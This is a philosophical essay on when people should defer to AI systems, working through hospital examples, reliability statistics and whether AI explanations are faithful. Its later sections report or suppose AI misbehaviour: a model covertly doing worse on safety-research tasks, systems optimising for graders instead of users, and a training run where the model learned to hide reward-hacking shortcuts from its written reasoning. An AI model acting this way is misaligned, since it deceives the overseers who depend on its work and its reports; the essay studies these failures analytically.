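Lackey objects that preemption would justify far too much. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that she does best by believing what her community's leaders say. Preemption would make the resulting beliefs rational and set aside the evidence that might have changed her mind. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can show that someone is not an authority. If a physician orders a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient should trust the physician less than her own belief that this is too many.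 But Lackey points out that the order looks outrageous only in light of what the patient already believes about pills. She can notice that something is wrong only by relying on those beliefs, and then she is weighing evidence, which preemption rules out.

Lackey therefore holds the total evidence view, which says that an expert's word is always one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest, even if it is very strong. She compares experts to expert witnesses at a trial, where both sides often bring their own and the jurors have to evaluate everything they have heard. Katherine Dormandy and Christoph Jäger hold versions of this view. Lange also credits them with the complaint that preemption detaches people from the reasons they had and leaves them with only the authority's belief, which can set their thinking back.

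Lackey answers the track-record argument by saying that a person could get the same score by always letting the expert's word outweigh her own reasons instead of replacing them. She could get a better score by following the expert except when she knows the expert is wrong. That is true, but people often feel certain when they are mistaken, and an exception helps only if she is right more often than the expert in the cases where she makes it. Raz's own wording supports Lackey better, because he assumes that "there is no other relevant information available", so his argument does not cover a person who has some.

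### The hospital case in numbers

Suppose that half of the hospital's patients would come back within thirty days if they went home today. The system predicts this correctly for 90 percent of patients and the doctor for 70 percent, and each is equally accurate with patients who would return and patients who wouldn't. Their errors are independent, so the doctor is equally likely to be wrong whether the system is right or wrong. These figures are invented, and simpler than a real ward's would be.

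Out of 1,000 patients, the doctor and the system will both be right about 630 and both wrong about 30. The system alone will be right about 270, and the doctor alone about 70. They agree on 660 patients and are right about 95 percent of them. When they disagree, the system is right about 270 of 340 patients, or 79 percent.

The doctor should therefore follow the system when they disagree, as Raz would advise. If she followed it in only half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she would get 800 patients right instead of 900. But her own opinion should still affect how confident she is. Full preemption would leave her 90 percent sure of every answer, whereas she should be 95 percent sure when she agrees with the system and 79 percent sure when she doesn't. For a risky operation, she might reasonably go ahead if she were 95 percent sure but order another test if she were only 79 percent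 sure.

Odds make it easier to add further evidence. The system's verdict favours its answer 9 to 1, and the doctor's contrary judgment favours the opposite answer 7 to 3. Combined, they give odds of 27 to 7 in the system's favour, the same 79 percent. Suppose the system clears a patient to go home, and afterwards his daughter tells the doctor that he has been hiding his tablets. The doctor considers this 20 times as likely if the system is wrong as if it is right. If she had no opinion beforehand, the odds become 9 to 20, and the chance that the system is right falls to 31 percent. If she already disagreed with it on separate grounds, the chance falls to 16 percent. In both cases she should overrule it.

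The result also depends on the even starting odds. If only 100 of the 1,000 patients would return, the system will correctly warn about 90 of them and wrongly warn about 90 of the other 900. A warning is then only 50 percent likely to be right, although the system is still right about 90 percent of patients. If the doctor disagrees with the warning, the chance that the patient will return is 30 percent. That might still justify keeping him another night, depending on how dangerous a return would be.

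The least realistic of these assumptions is that the doctor and the system make errors independently. They read the same chart, and the system learned from notes that doctors wrote. A wrong temperature in the chart could mislead both. The table keeps the system's accuracy at 90 percent, the doctor's at 70 percent, and the starting odds even. It changes only how many of the system's 100 errors the doctor shares.

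| Out of 1,000 patients | She shares 30 errors (independent) | She shares 75 errors | She shares all 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 675 | 700 |
| Only the system right | 270 | 225 | 200 |
| Only the doctor right | 70 | 25 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 75 | 100 |
| Chance the system is right when they agree | 95% | 90% | 87.5% |
| Chance the system is right when they disagree | 79% | 90% | 100% |

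In the middle column, the doctor agrees with the system three-quarters of the time whether it is right or wrong. Her opinion therefore adds nothing, just as the followers' opinions added nothing to the guru's, and preemption gives exactly the right answer. In the last column, her agreement should make her slightly *less* sure, because she agrees with the system every time it is wrong but not every time it is right.

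Constantin and Grundmann's *Epistemic Authority* defends a limited form of preemption on similar grounds. It argues that when a layperson learns what an authority believes, she usually also gets reason to think the authority has evaluated her evidence better than she did, so she should stop relying on that evidence directly. This seems right where the authority really had her evidence, and it makes much of the dispute a factual question about whether the user knows anything that the system's answer doesn't already reflect. A hospital could investigate this by having doctors record their judgment before they see the system's, then counting how often both are wrong about the same patient.

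### Letting the expert choose

So far the system has only answered yes or no, but many systems give probabilities. A natural rule is to adopt an expert's probabilities on learning them. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this fails for experts who aren't sure that they are the expert. Suppose a woman is the best judge of some matter but is only 90 percent sure that she is. Anyone who takes it as given that she is the best judge must be 100 percent sure of it, so they can't also adopt her 90 percent.

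They propose instead that deferring to someone means preferring, for any decision, to have the choice based on that person's probabilities rather than one's own, while keeping one's own aims. They then prove that people have this preference exactly when they expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than their own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. A measure is reasonable, roughly, if people expect their best score from giving the estimate they really hold.

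The words "any decision" make this a demanding standard, and a system can fail it while being right far more often than its user. Suppose the hospital's system is right about 90 percent of patients but always gives its answers a probability of 99 percent. Suppose also that half the patients would return if discharged, and that sending home someone who will return does as much harm as 50 unnecessary nights in hospital. A doctor should then discharge only patients whose risk of returning is below about 2 percent. The system puts the risk at 1 percent for everyone it clears, so a doctor who relied on that figure would send them all home, and 10 percent of them would return. Out of 1,000 patients, the system's errors would do as much harm as 2,550 unnecessary nights. A doctor who knew only that half the patients return would keep everyone in, causing 500 unnecessary nights. She should use the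 system's answers, but she shouldn't base this decision on its probabilities.

Even when an expert meets the standard, the user may do better to adjust the expert's judgment than to copy it. *Local Trust*, an essay on the same theory, describes a weather forecaster called Alice. Her listener thinks the chance of rain is 40 percent and would rather bet on rain using her forecast, whatever it turns out to be, than using his own figure. But he also has information about her record, so when she says 75 percent, his best estimate is 70. The theorem therefore supports preferring the expert's judgment to the opinion one had beforehand, but it doesn't support ignoring what else one knows.

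### When should a user not defer to an AI?

Lange accepts that some AI systems could count as authorities, because they are better placed than their users to get certain questions right. But he argues that the usual objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI.

His first concern is that people know human experts overlook things, but may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered whatever they know. The doctor might then dismiss the daughter's remark about the tablets, even though the system never received it. This assumption can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice against one's own evidence. He also revisits Lackey's insular communities. Their members can sometimes catch a leader in a contradiction, but an AI system can shape what its users see, which makes it harder for them to notice that it has misled them.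 This is a more serious worry for a search engine or a chatbot than for a readmission model. Finally, people who replace their own reasons with a human expert's judgment can often reconstruct some of the expert's reasoning, but an opaque system gives them only an answer.

Lange's alternative is to defer to a system with a well-established advantage by default, and to withhold or reconsider deference under any of four conditions:

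1. The question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees with it.
4. The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

He thinks few current systems easily qualify for this default, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to tell when a condition applies. Narrow medical imaging systems that have been through rigorous clinical validation come closest.

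Lange calls this a total evidence view, but the rule is closer to limited preemption than the name suggests. If none of the conditions applies, the user defers. The doctor who is right 70 percent of the time is not a comparable authority, so under this rule her disagreement changes nothing. The rule picks the correct answer to follow, since the system is still right in 79 percent of their disagreements, but it leaves out that she should be less sure of that answer than usual.

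The hospital can provide much of the evidence needed to check the first three conditions by publishing which kinds of patients it tested the system on, keeping a log of errors and paying for a second system trained on different data. The doctor has to judge the fourth, which is whether she knows something the system did not take into account.

She can often tell whether the system *received* a piece of information. If it reads only the written notes and nobody wrote down the daughter's remark, it did not receive the remark. But the notes might contain other signs of the same fact, such as blood tests showing too little of the drug. With a general-purpose assistant that can search the patient's whole record, she may not know what it received either.

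The doctor is much less likely to be able to tell whether the system *used* the information. She could ask a colleague whether he had taken the tablets into account. Lange suggests that users can give the AI their additional reasons and ask for an updated assessment. If the doctor adds the remark to the notes and the predicted risk jumps, the system probably hadn't fully accounted for it. If the prediction barely moves, she can't tell whether the system had already detected the problem from the blood tests or is unable to use such a remark.

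Her decision depends on how likely she thinks it is that the system missed the problem with the tablets. With no other opinion of her own, she should give the system's answer a 31 percent chance of being right if it missed the problem, and a 90 percent chance if it had already allowed for it. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, the chance is about 60 percent, so the system's answer is still more likely to be right than the opposite one. The opposite answer becomes more likely only when she is at least about two-thirds sure that the system missed the problem. Vendors could make this judgment easier by publishing a complete list of what a system reads and when it last read each item.

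### Does an expert have to understand?

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that an AI system can be an expert, however accurate it is. They argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that these systems lack and intellectual abilities that they do not show. They therefore reject the idea that people must rely on a system because it predicts well. But if a person successfully makes the system part of her own thinking, the two together can form a "hybrid" agent that is both an expert and an authority.

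Goldman's definition is less strict about understanding but is still hard to apply to machines. On his definition, an expert has many true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions. The readmission model answers new questions well, but it is odd to say that it believes anything about its patients. A general-purpose model that can discuss a diagnosis and respond to objections is harder to exclude. Lange argues that AI systems already clearly serve as authorities, so we should drop any definition that requires beliefs. His opponents will say that he assumes AI systems are authorities when he needs to show it.

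A creationist teacher in Lackey's chapter is a better example for his side. She does not believe in human evolution, but she can still teach it accurately, and her pupils can learn from her. So a source can be reliable without believing what it says. But the teacher is passing on what biologists understand, while an opaque system may produce a correct answer that nobody understands.

The label "expert" makes no difference when choosing between the system's answer and the doctor's. The 79 percent comes from counting right and wrong answers, regardless of what produced them. Understanding matters more when a patient is unlike any in the hospital's tests. The system's past score is a poor guide there, but a doctor who knows how pneumonia damages the lungs can reason about the unusual case.

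It also matters when the patient asks a question. Lackey imagines Matilda, an oncologist whose patient's test results arrive on her day off. Her colleague Nancy reviews them and has time to tell her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells the patient the diagnosis. She is right, and Lackey allows that she may know it, but she can't answer his questions. Lackey thinks she shouldn't have stated the diagnosis on that basis, because an expert who makes a claim in her own field must be able to respond to questions and challenges. The ward doctor is in much the same position if she tells the man with pneumonia that he is not well enough to leave, and her only reason is the system's advice. Matilda, however, can ask Nancy to explain the results before she next sees her patient.

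## Can a machine's track record stand in for its reasons?

If Nancy had been careless with the test results or made up the diagnosis, she would have to answer for it. Koskinen argues that modern science depends on people being answerable to each other in this way. Research teams divide their work so finely that nobody could check all of it. A biologist who uses a colleague's statistics has to assume that he didn't invent data, skip the tedious steps or steal her ideas. She also depends on his judgment about which risks are acceptable. For example, deciding how much evidence is enough to call a chemical safe means weighing the harm of wrongly calling it safe against the harm of wrongly calling it dangerous.

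Koskinen calls this the "necessary trust view" and says that philosophers who study scientific collaboration largely accept it. On this view, scientists don't have to trust one another blindly, because they train each other, review each other's papers and keep records that other experts can check later. But reviewers can be dishonest too, so even these checks depend on trusting people. The arrangement is tolerable because everyone in it can take the blame for their own part.

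An opaque model can't take the blame for anything, and Koskinen thinks nobody can fully take it on the model's behalf, because even its builders don't know everything it learned from its data. Her example is a printed patch that Tom Brown and colleagues designed to attack image classifiers. People see a small, psychedelic jumble of colours, but the classifiers label almost any scene containing it a toaster. Nobody chose this behaviour, and it didn't come from biased data. Even a careful engineer who built such a classifier could not have warned its users about it.

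Some philosophers try to avoid the problem by treating a scientist and her tools as a single agent. She already relies on her memory without seeing how it works, so they think she can rely on an opaque model too. Koskinen answers that science doesn't accept hidden mental processes as evidence. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, but she has to defend it with an argument that others can check. If a model's output is itself the evidence, there may be no such argument. Koskinen doesn't object to opaque models that only suggest hypotheses for people to test by other means.

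### Who can answer for an opaque model?

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects that Koskinen asks too much of responsible people by holding that someone can take full responsibility for a tool only if they fully understand it. Parents are usually liable for the damage their three-year-old does, although his brain is more complex than any AI system and they often have no idea why he did it. Scientists don't fully understand their own brains either, so by Koskinen's standard no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions. Peters proposes a weaker standard, under which developers can take responsibility for a model if they can design, monitor and control it so that it works reliably. He also worries that Koskinen's standard would give companies an excuse when their products fail.

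The example of the child proves less than Peters needs, because a parent who pays for a neighbour's window takes responsibility for the damage but gives the neighbour no reason to believe the child's story about how it broke. Similarly, a company could pay compensation for every wrong diagnosis without giving anyone grounds to believe the next diagnosis. The comparison with scientists' own brains is stronger. Koskinen can reply that scientists offer public arguments, but Peters points out that these are often rationalisations constructed afterwards. His second reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), adds that all empirical science draws conclusions from limited evidence and may get them wrong, so insisting on full transparency from a model before relying on it is unusually demanding. That is fair, but to judge how uncertain to be about a particular model, people need to know how often it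 is wrong.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. AlphaFold2 is a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, research teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. The assessors don't know whose predictions they are marking. In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold2's predictions were often practically indistinguishable from the laboratory results. Ortmann concludes that scientists can rely on an opaque system even when there is no one they could trust to understand it, provided that trustworthy people have properly gathered compelling evidence that it is reliable for the purpose at hand.

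This answers a good deal of Koskinen's worry. People still have to trust someone, but they can trust the tester, who can answer completely for a test even if she knows nothing about the network. Testing helps less with choices about acceptable risk. A test shows how often predictions match the facts, but no fact settles how many unnecessary nights in hospital are worth one avoided emergency. This hardly matters for predicting the shape of a protein, but it matters a lot for a discharge system whose vendor gets paid for every readmission avoided.

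AlphaFold2 also puts pressure on older ideas about what scientific knowledge is. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) presents three claims that cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. Predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established scientific principles.
3. Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

The paper keeps the first two and gives up the third, using the philosopher Alexander Bird's idea that scientific knowledge need not belong to any individual scientist. Song (2026) also looks to the community, and argues that AlphaFold's reliability comes from how its predictions are connected to other scientific results and to the people who use them. If so, the CASP score is only part of the case for AlphaFold2. Biologists also use its predictions in experiments, where they may notice if a predicted shape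 is badly wrong.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on such models, but thinks philosophers have misdescribed why. Treating a model as a kind of instrument doesn't explain it, because relying on an instrument is justified by a physical process that connects it to the thing it measures. Astronomers in the seventeenth century used telescopes without knowing how lenses magnify, and people tested liquids with litmus for centuries before anyone had heard of pH. Because of that physical connection, they only had to find the conditions in which the instrument worked. No such process connects a trained network to a protein. The network's output is the result of one enormous formula, which would be the same on any computer.

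Simulations run on formulas too, but people chose those formulas for reasons they can state. A physicist who simulates a pendulum knows which equations the program solves, why they describe pendulums and when the method of solving them fails. She could in principle do the calculations of either the simulation or a trained network by hand, but she would not know what principles the network's calculations express.

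Relying on an expert differs from relying on a model because somebody can check the expert's reasons. Duede imagines a mathematician who tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist can't follow the proof, but he knows that the mathematician has a good reputation and that other mathematicians have reviewed it. This is good enough because there is a proof and somebody has checked it, which is where Hardwig says a chain of experts has to end. Even if a model has reasons for its output, as Duede supposes for the sake of argument, nobody can evaluate them, so the chain still has no proper end.

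Duede concludes that reliance on these models needs a new kind of justification, and he hopes that experiments on the models themselves will eventually supply it. The litmus example suggests that the difference may be one of degree. Litmus users had no theory, only long experience of the paper changing colour in the same way each time. A fixed network can also give the same output whenever it gets the same input. But litmus responds to very little besides acidity, so a few hundred trials cover most of what could happen to it. A network that reads hospital notes can respond to any combination of words, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of those combinations.

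### Reliability without transparency

Computational reliabilism is the most developed theory of how people can rely on opaque systems. Durán and Formanek first proposed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). It builds on Goldman's older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. If a computation is reliable in this sense, a person is justified in believing its results even if she can't follow it. Durán has since extended the theory to algorithms more broadly.

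Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply it to medicine with an imaginary system called dose-AI, which calculates chemotherapy doses. Nobody can follow its calculations. Doctors may still believe that a dose is right if dose-AI usually gets doses right, and they can look for four indicators that it does:

- **Verification and validation.** Verification compares a program's answers with solutions that people already know to be correct, and validation compares them with experimental data.
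- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers find out whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of the model, for instance of a poor simplification.
- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** This includes what happened with earlier systems and with the methods used to design, write and run them.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the system and its results against what they know of the field.

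Past performance is therefore only part of the case for dose-AI. If it recommended a bigger dose whenever someone entered a patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, robustness tests might reveal the fault before it affected a patient. An oncologist might notice an absurd dose even if the system had never made a mistake before.

Koskinen accepts that the theory describes how scientists actually use opaque systems, but objects that it has no place for responsibility. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) joins a related dispute between the philosophers Baron and Fan. Baron thinks people can appropriately *trust* an unexplainable system if they have sound inductive evidence for it, while Fan thinks its opacity rules out trust. Robertson finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows. Someone who only wants to know whether to use the dose doesn't have to settle that question,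 because she only needs to rely on the system, not trust it.

Durán and Jongsma say that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe. Another, also to be safe, waits for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both doctors believe the algorithm, and a better track record would not settle which of them is right.

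Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, want to keep the theory but think it measures the wrong thing, because reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. They helped to study a rescue robot that police could send into a building where someone may have built a dirty bomb. The robot's screen might label an object "door, 100%". A developer who knows the software's weaknesses takes this as a good guess, while a new user may take it as certain. The robot also maps radiation, but its designers intended the map for radiation from solid objects. In a laboratory with contaminated air, an officer who knows this will distrust the map, while one who doesn't may walk in. The same output gives one officer reliable beliefs and the other unreliable ones.

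This is right, and it makes many published accuracy figures less useful than they look. In the hospital example, the system was right for 90 percent of patients, but only 80 percent of the final decisions were correct because the doctor overruled it in half of their disagreements. The hospital's two-year comparison measured the system alone. To find out how well its doctors decide with the system's help, the hospital would have to run something closer to a clinical trial, which Schmidt and Blatt also suggest.

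Schmidt and Blatt also object that the theory doesn't specify how much reliability is enough. They borrow a well-known example in which a man wants to deposit a cheque on a Friday afternoon, sees a long queue and remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would mean a small fine, he can go home. If it would be a disaster, he should check the opening hours, even though his memory is equally good in both cases. They infer that the stakes affect whether he *knows* that the bank will be open. Other philosophers think the stakes only affect what he should do. On either view, a hospital needs better evidence to rely on dose-AI than to rely on a program that sorts the post.

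Few patients or police officers could collect such evidence, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. Developers would have to give certifiers a "construction model", which lists the main components, how they interact, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. This requirement is a partial concession to critics of opacity, because certifiers need some idea of what could go wrong to know what to test, even if they don't need to follow every calculation.

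### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose a certifier runs dose-AI on 1,000 independent cases and it gets every one right. At the usual 95 percent level of confidence, the certifier can rule out failure rates above about 0.3 percent, but not lower ones. This is because, if the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in 1,000 cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 0.3 percent. A failure rate of 0.3 percent would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses, so 1,000 correct answers can't show that the system almost never fails.

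That is an upper limit, and the real rate could be far lower. After *n* trials without a failure, the limit is about 3 divided by *n*. The table also shows how often a test would miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 cases.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures that rate would mean in a million uses | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 fault |
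|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 5% |

If one serious overdose in 10,000 patients is too many, the certifier needs about 30,000 trials without a serious overdose. If the hospital will accept only one in a million, she needs about three million, which is more than most hospitals could ever provide.

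For systems that fail fairly often, smaller tests can be enough. If the readmission system is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, its true accuracy is probably between 88 and 92 percent, which is precise enough for the hospital. But very small tests give only a very rough estimate. NYUTron was right about nine of 11 returning patients, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 48 to 98 percent.

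These calculations assume that the trials are independent, which is often untrue. If the 1,000 cases are 50 patients with 20 slight variations each, and the system handles all versions of a patient alike, the certifier has closer to 50 trials. The limit then rises from 0.3 percent to about 6 percent.

They also assume that nobody picked the record because it was clean. Imagine 100 companies, each with a system that fails 0.3 percent of the time. If each runs 1,000 trials, about five of them will see no failures, just by luck. A buyer who hears only from those five will think she has found five exceptional products. Duede raises a related difficulty with judging deep learning as a whole by its successes, since nobody has access to the countless models that researchers trained and then abandoned.

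### Which cases does the record cover?

Even a large, honestly kept record covers only particular cases. Suppose the hospital tested its readmission system on 10,000 patients and it was right about 9,000 of them, or 90 percent. Five hundred of the 10,000 were on dialysis for kidney failure. The system was right about 92 percent of the other patients but only 52 percent of those on dialysis, which is little better than tossing a coin. A doctor treating a dialysis patient should judge the system by its 52 percent accuracy on such patients rather than its overall 90 percent.

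She might want to narrow the comparison further, since her patient is also over seventy and has pneumonia, but each added condition leaves fewer cases. The figure for dialysis patients is accurate to within about four percentage points. If only 11 of them were over seventy with pneumonia, the range would be as uselessly wide as the one for NYUTron. Philosophers call the problem of choosing a comparison group the reference class problem, and it has no general solution. The group must be narrow enough that its members resemble the patient and large enough to give a reliable figure, and someone has to judge which resemblances matter.

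Statistics alone aren't enough to make that judgment. Scorzato (2024) goes further, arguing that assessing any model's reliability requires being able to interpret it, which seems too strong. A kidney specialist might suspect trouble with dialysis patients because their blood tests look abnormal even when they are doing well. She could then check the network's results for those patients separately, without knowing anything about how it works. But she can only check the groups that occur to her. If the network does badly on patients whose notes contain some harmless abbreviation, her knowledge of kidneys won't lead her to check them.

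The mix of cases can also change. If the hospital opened a kidney unit and dialysis patients rose from 5 to 30 percent of discharges, the system's overall accuracy would fall from 90 to 80 percent, even though the system had not changed. Moving a system to another hospital can have the same effect. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, differed in reliability between a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital. This is why Lange would have users reconsider deferring to a system outside the domain where people have validated it.

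AlphaFold2 has boundaries of this kind too. CASP can only use proteins that laboratories have managed to measure, so its scores are weaker evidence of how AlphaFold2 performs on proteins that are hard to measure, for which predictions would be most useful. AlphaFold2 also estimates how accurate each of its predictions is. Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin report that in a later round of CASP, these estimates varied among models of multi-chain proteins even when the models were very similar in quality. A biologist who has learned to rely on the estimates for single chains should not assume that they work equally well for multi-chain proteins.

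Duede gives two more reasons why a good score may not carry over. Training often yields many models that do equally well on the test, and researchers treat them as interchangeable, but they can behave very differently once people use them. A vendor who retrains a system therefore can't assume the old version's record applies to the new one. Also, in some fields, extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve would suggest, so a test may include many strange cases and still miss most kinds.

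Relying on a system can also make its record misleading. Suppose the readmission system issues 100 warnings, and 90 of those patients would have come back. Doctors keep all 100 in hospital and treat them, which prevents 60 of the returns. The hospital's records will then show 30 returns and 70 apparent false alarms, making the system look much less accurate than it was. The hospital avoided this during its two-year test because doctors couldn't see the predictions. Weather forecasters don't have this problem, since a forecast doesn't affect the rain. Once doctors act on the advice, the hospital can keep an accurate record only by withholding the advice for some patients, and it would have to justify that to them.

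### When the framing changes the work

The behaviour of the system discussed so far depends on the patient, not on who is asking or why. Litmus likewise turns red in acid whether or not anyone is marking the result. A general-purpose language model, however, gets a written description of its task, which often indicates what the work is for and who will judge it. The model's output can depend on these things too.

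Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that an AI system that seeks out and spreads information with little human input needs more than competence to be trustworthy. In their view, people should also be able to prove the system wrong, and it should behave as a good inquirer would.

Suppose a company tests a general-purpose model on two equally hard sets of 100 coding tasks. The written descriptions present the first set as work on a commercial product and the second as safety research. The model completes 80 tasks in the first set and 50 in the second, and nothing in its output indicates that it could have done better on the second.

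Anyone who knew only the first score would expect 60 percent more completed safety work than they would get. The average over all 200 tasks, 65 percent, is wrong for each kind. Separate scores for each kind of work would reveal the gap, as in the dialysis case. But there was a medical reason to suspect that dialysis patients were harder to predict, while these tasks are matched, so their difficulty gives no reason to expect a gap. A tester would have to think of varying the stated purpose, and the possible purposes are endless.

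The low score is also hard to interpret. A record of failures normally shows what a system can't do, but this model did better on comparable tasks that were described differently. Open refusals would at least have been visible in the record, whereas covertly poor work looks just like honest failure at a hard task.

Grading can also make a track record misleading. Developers often train a model by rewarding outputs that graders score well, but graders may not want exactly what users want. If the people who test the finished model use similar graders, testing won't show the difference. Suppose graders and users want the same answer to 95 of a test's 100 questions. A system that gives graders what they want will score the same on those 95 as one that gives users what they want, and higher on the other five. A buyer who chose by track record would pick the wrong system, and a longer test of the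 same kind would only make her more confident in her choice. Asimov's engineers were in a similar position with Cutie, whose reasons differed from theirs but happened to call for the same action in the storm.

Neither problem is much of a worry with a system like NYUTron. The discharge note it reads doesn't describe who will grade the prediction, and a hospital can compare the prediction with what happened to the patient instead of relying on a grader's opinion. A general assistant that writes the discharge plan is harder to test this way, because somebody has to decide whether the plan was good.

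## Do the system's own explanations help?

A track record describes how a system performs across many patients, but the ward doctor may still want to know why it advises against sending this particular man home. Suppose the vendor adds a reason for each warning to the discharge form. She would need to know whether the reason is *faithful*, meaning that it describes what actually produced the score, and whether reading it makes her better at deciding when to follow the advice.

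An explanation can be faithful to how the system reached its answer without helping the reader, or the reverse. If the night nurses' phrase for patients who worry them raised the man's score, a box that names the phrase is faithful but doesn't help her find his clot. A box that suggests a clot could help her find it even if it misreports how the network reached the score. Similarly, a mathematician can check a proof without caring how anyone came up with it. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, point out that a reader may accept a wrong answer even when the explanation faithfully describes how the system reached it.

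### Lists of what mattered

One common kind of explanation lists the inputs that affected the score most. Software makes the list afterward by changing the inputs and recording how the output changes. One method, LIME, creates many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple formula to the network's answers on them. Another, SHAP, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages how far each one moves the score.

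Suppose the man's record contains both the nurses' phrase and a worrying blood test. The network would put his risk at 20 percent with neither, 60 percent with either one alone, and 70 percent with both. Deleting just one of them lowers the score by only 10 points, so a list made by deletion would suggest that neither matters much. SHAP would give each of them 25 points, the average of the 40 it adds when it comes first and the 10 it adds when it comes second. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a doctor who sees only the final list may not know which one was used. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, note that methods of this kind often give conflicting results for the same model and the same case.

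### Reasons in plain English

A general-purpose language model can give its reasons in prose. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps can affect the answer, because the model produces each new word from all the words before it, including its own. But each word also involves a great deal of calculation that doesn't appear in the text, and the text need not include everything that affected the answer. Users often don't see the full text either. According to Lack and colleagues, some products show a summary by a smaller model, or just a label such as "analysing".

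Researchers don't know the process that actually produced an answer, so they can't compare the model's stated reasoning with it and test faithfulness indirectly instead. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes into it or reword it. If the answer stays the same after half the steps are deleted, those steps probably had little effect on it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test for contradictions. For example, researchers could ask a model whether patient A is at greater risk than patient B and, separately, whether B is at greater risk than A. If it answers yes both times and gives a coherent medical argument for each, something other than those arguments is probably determining its answers.

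Other experiments put a hint in the prompt. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Siegel and Turpin describe prompts that mention a Stanford professor who believes the answer is A, with training that rewards A even when it is wrong. The models learned to answer A and wrote arguments for it that didn't mention the professor. Lack and colleagues cite Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) among the evidence that written reasoning may not represent the process behind an answer. Models that reason at length before answering do better on such tests than models that don't, but their explanations are still not entirely faithful.

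### Why pressure on the reasons makes them worse

A training accident at Google shows how written reasoning can become less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's safety work on that model. The safety report describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended, such as rigging a test so that it passes.

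*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that the model left 11.2 percent of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4 percent by the end. Words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more common. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that exposing the reasoning to grading caused the change.

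If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, 1,000 shortcuts at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. The number mentioned in the model's reasoning would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while the number not mentioned would have risen from 112 to about 459. Someone who relied on the reasoning alone would have concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

This can happen because of how the rewards add up. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task earns 5 points on average, a shortcut earns 10, and any mention of the shortcut loses 4. A shortcut then earns 6 points if the model mentions it and 10 if it doesn't. The penalty lowers the reward for openly taking shortcuts, but it gives the model no reason to prefer honest work. Training strengthens whatever earns the most, so it favors unmentioned shortcuts even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Similarly,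 when an insurer pays only for hospital stays that the notes justify in certain words, those words soon appear in the notes and reveal less about the patients.

The reasoning still has some value. Even at the end of Google's run, it mentioned nearly two-thirds of the model's shortcuts. A mention is strong evidence of a shortcut, while the absence of a mention is weaker evidence that there wasn't one. Suppose 10 percent of solutions involve a shortcut, and the reasoning never mentions one when there isn't one. At the omission rate from the start of the run, finding no mention lowers the chance of a shortcut from 10 percent to 1.2 percent. At the final rate, it lowers the chance only to 3.9 percent.

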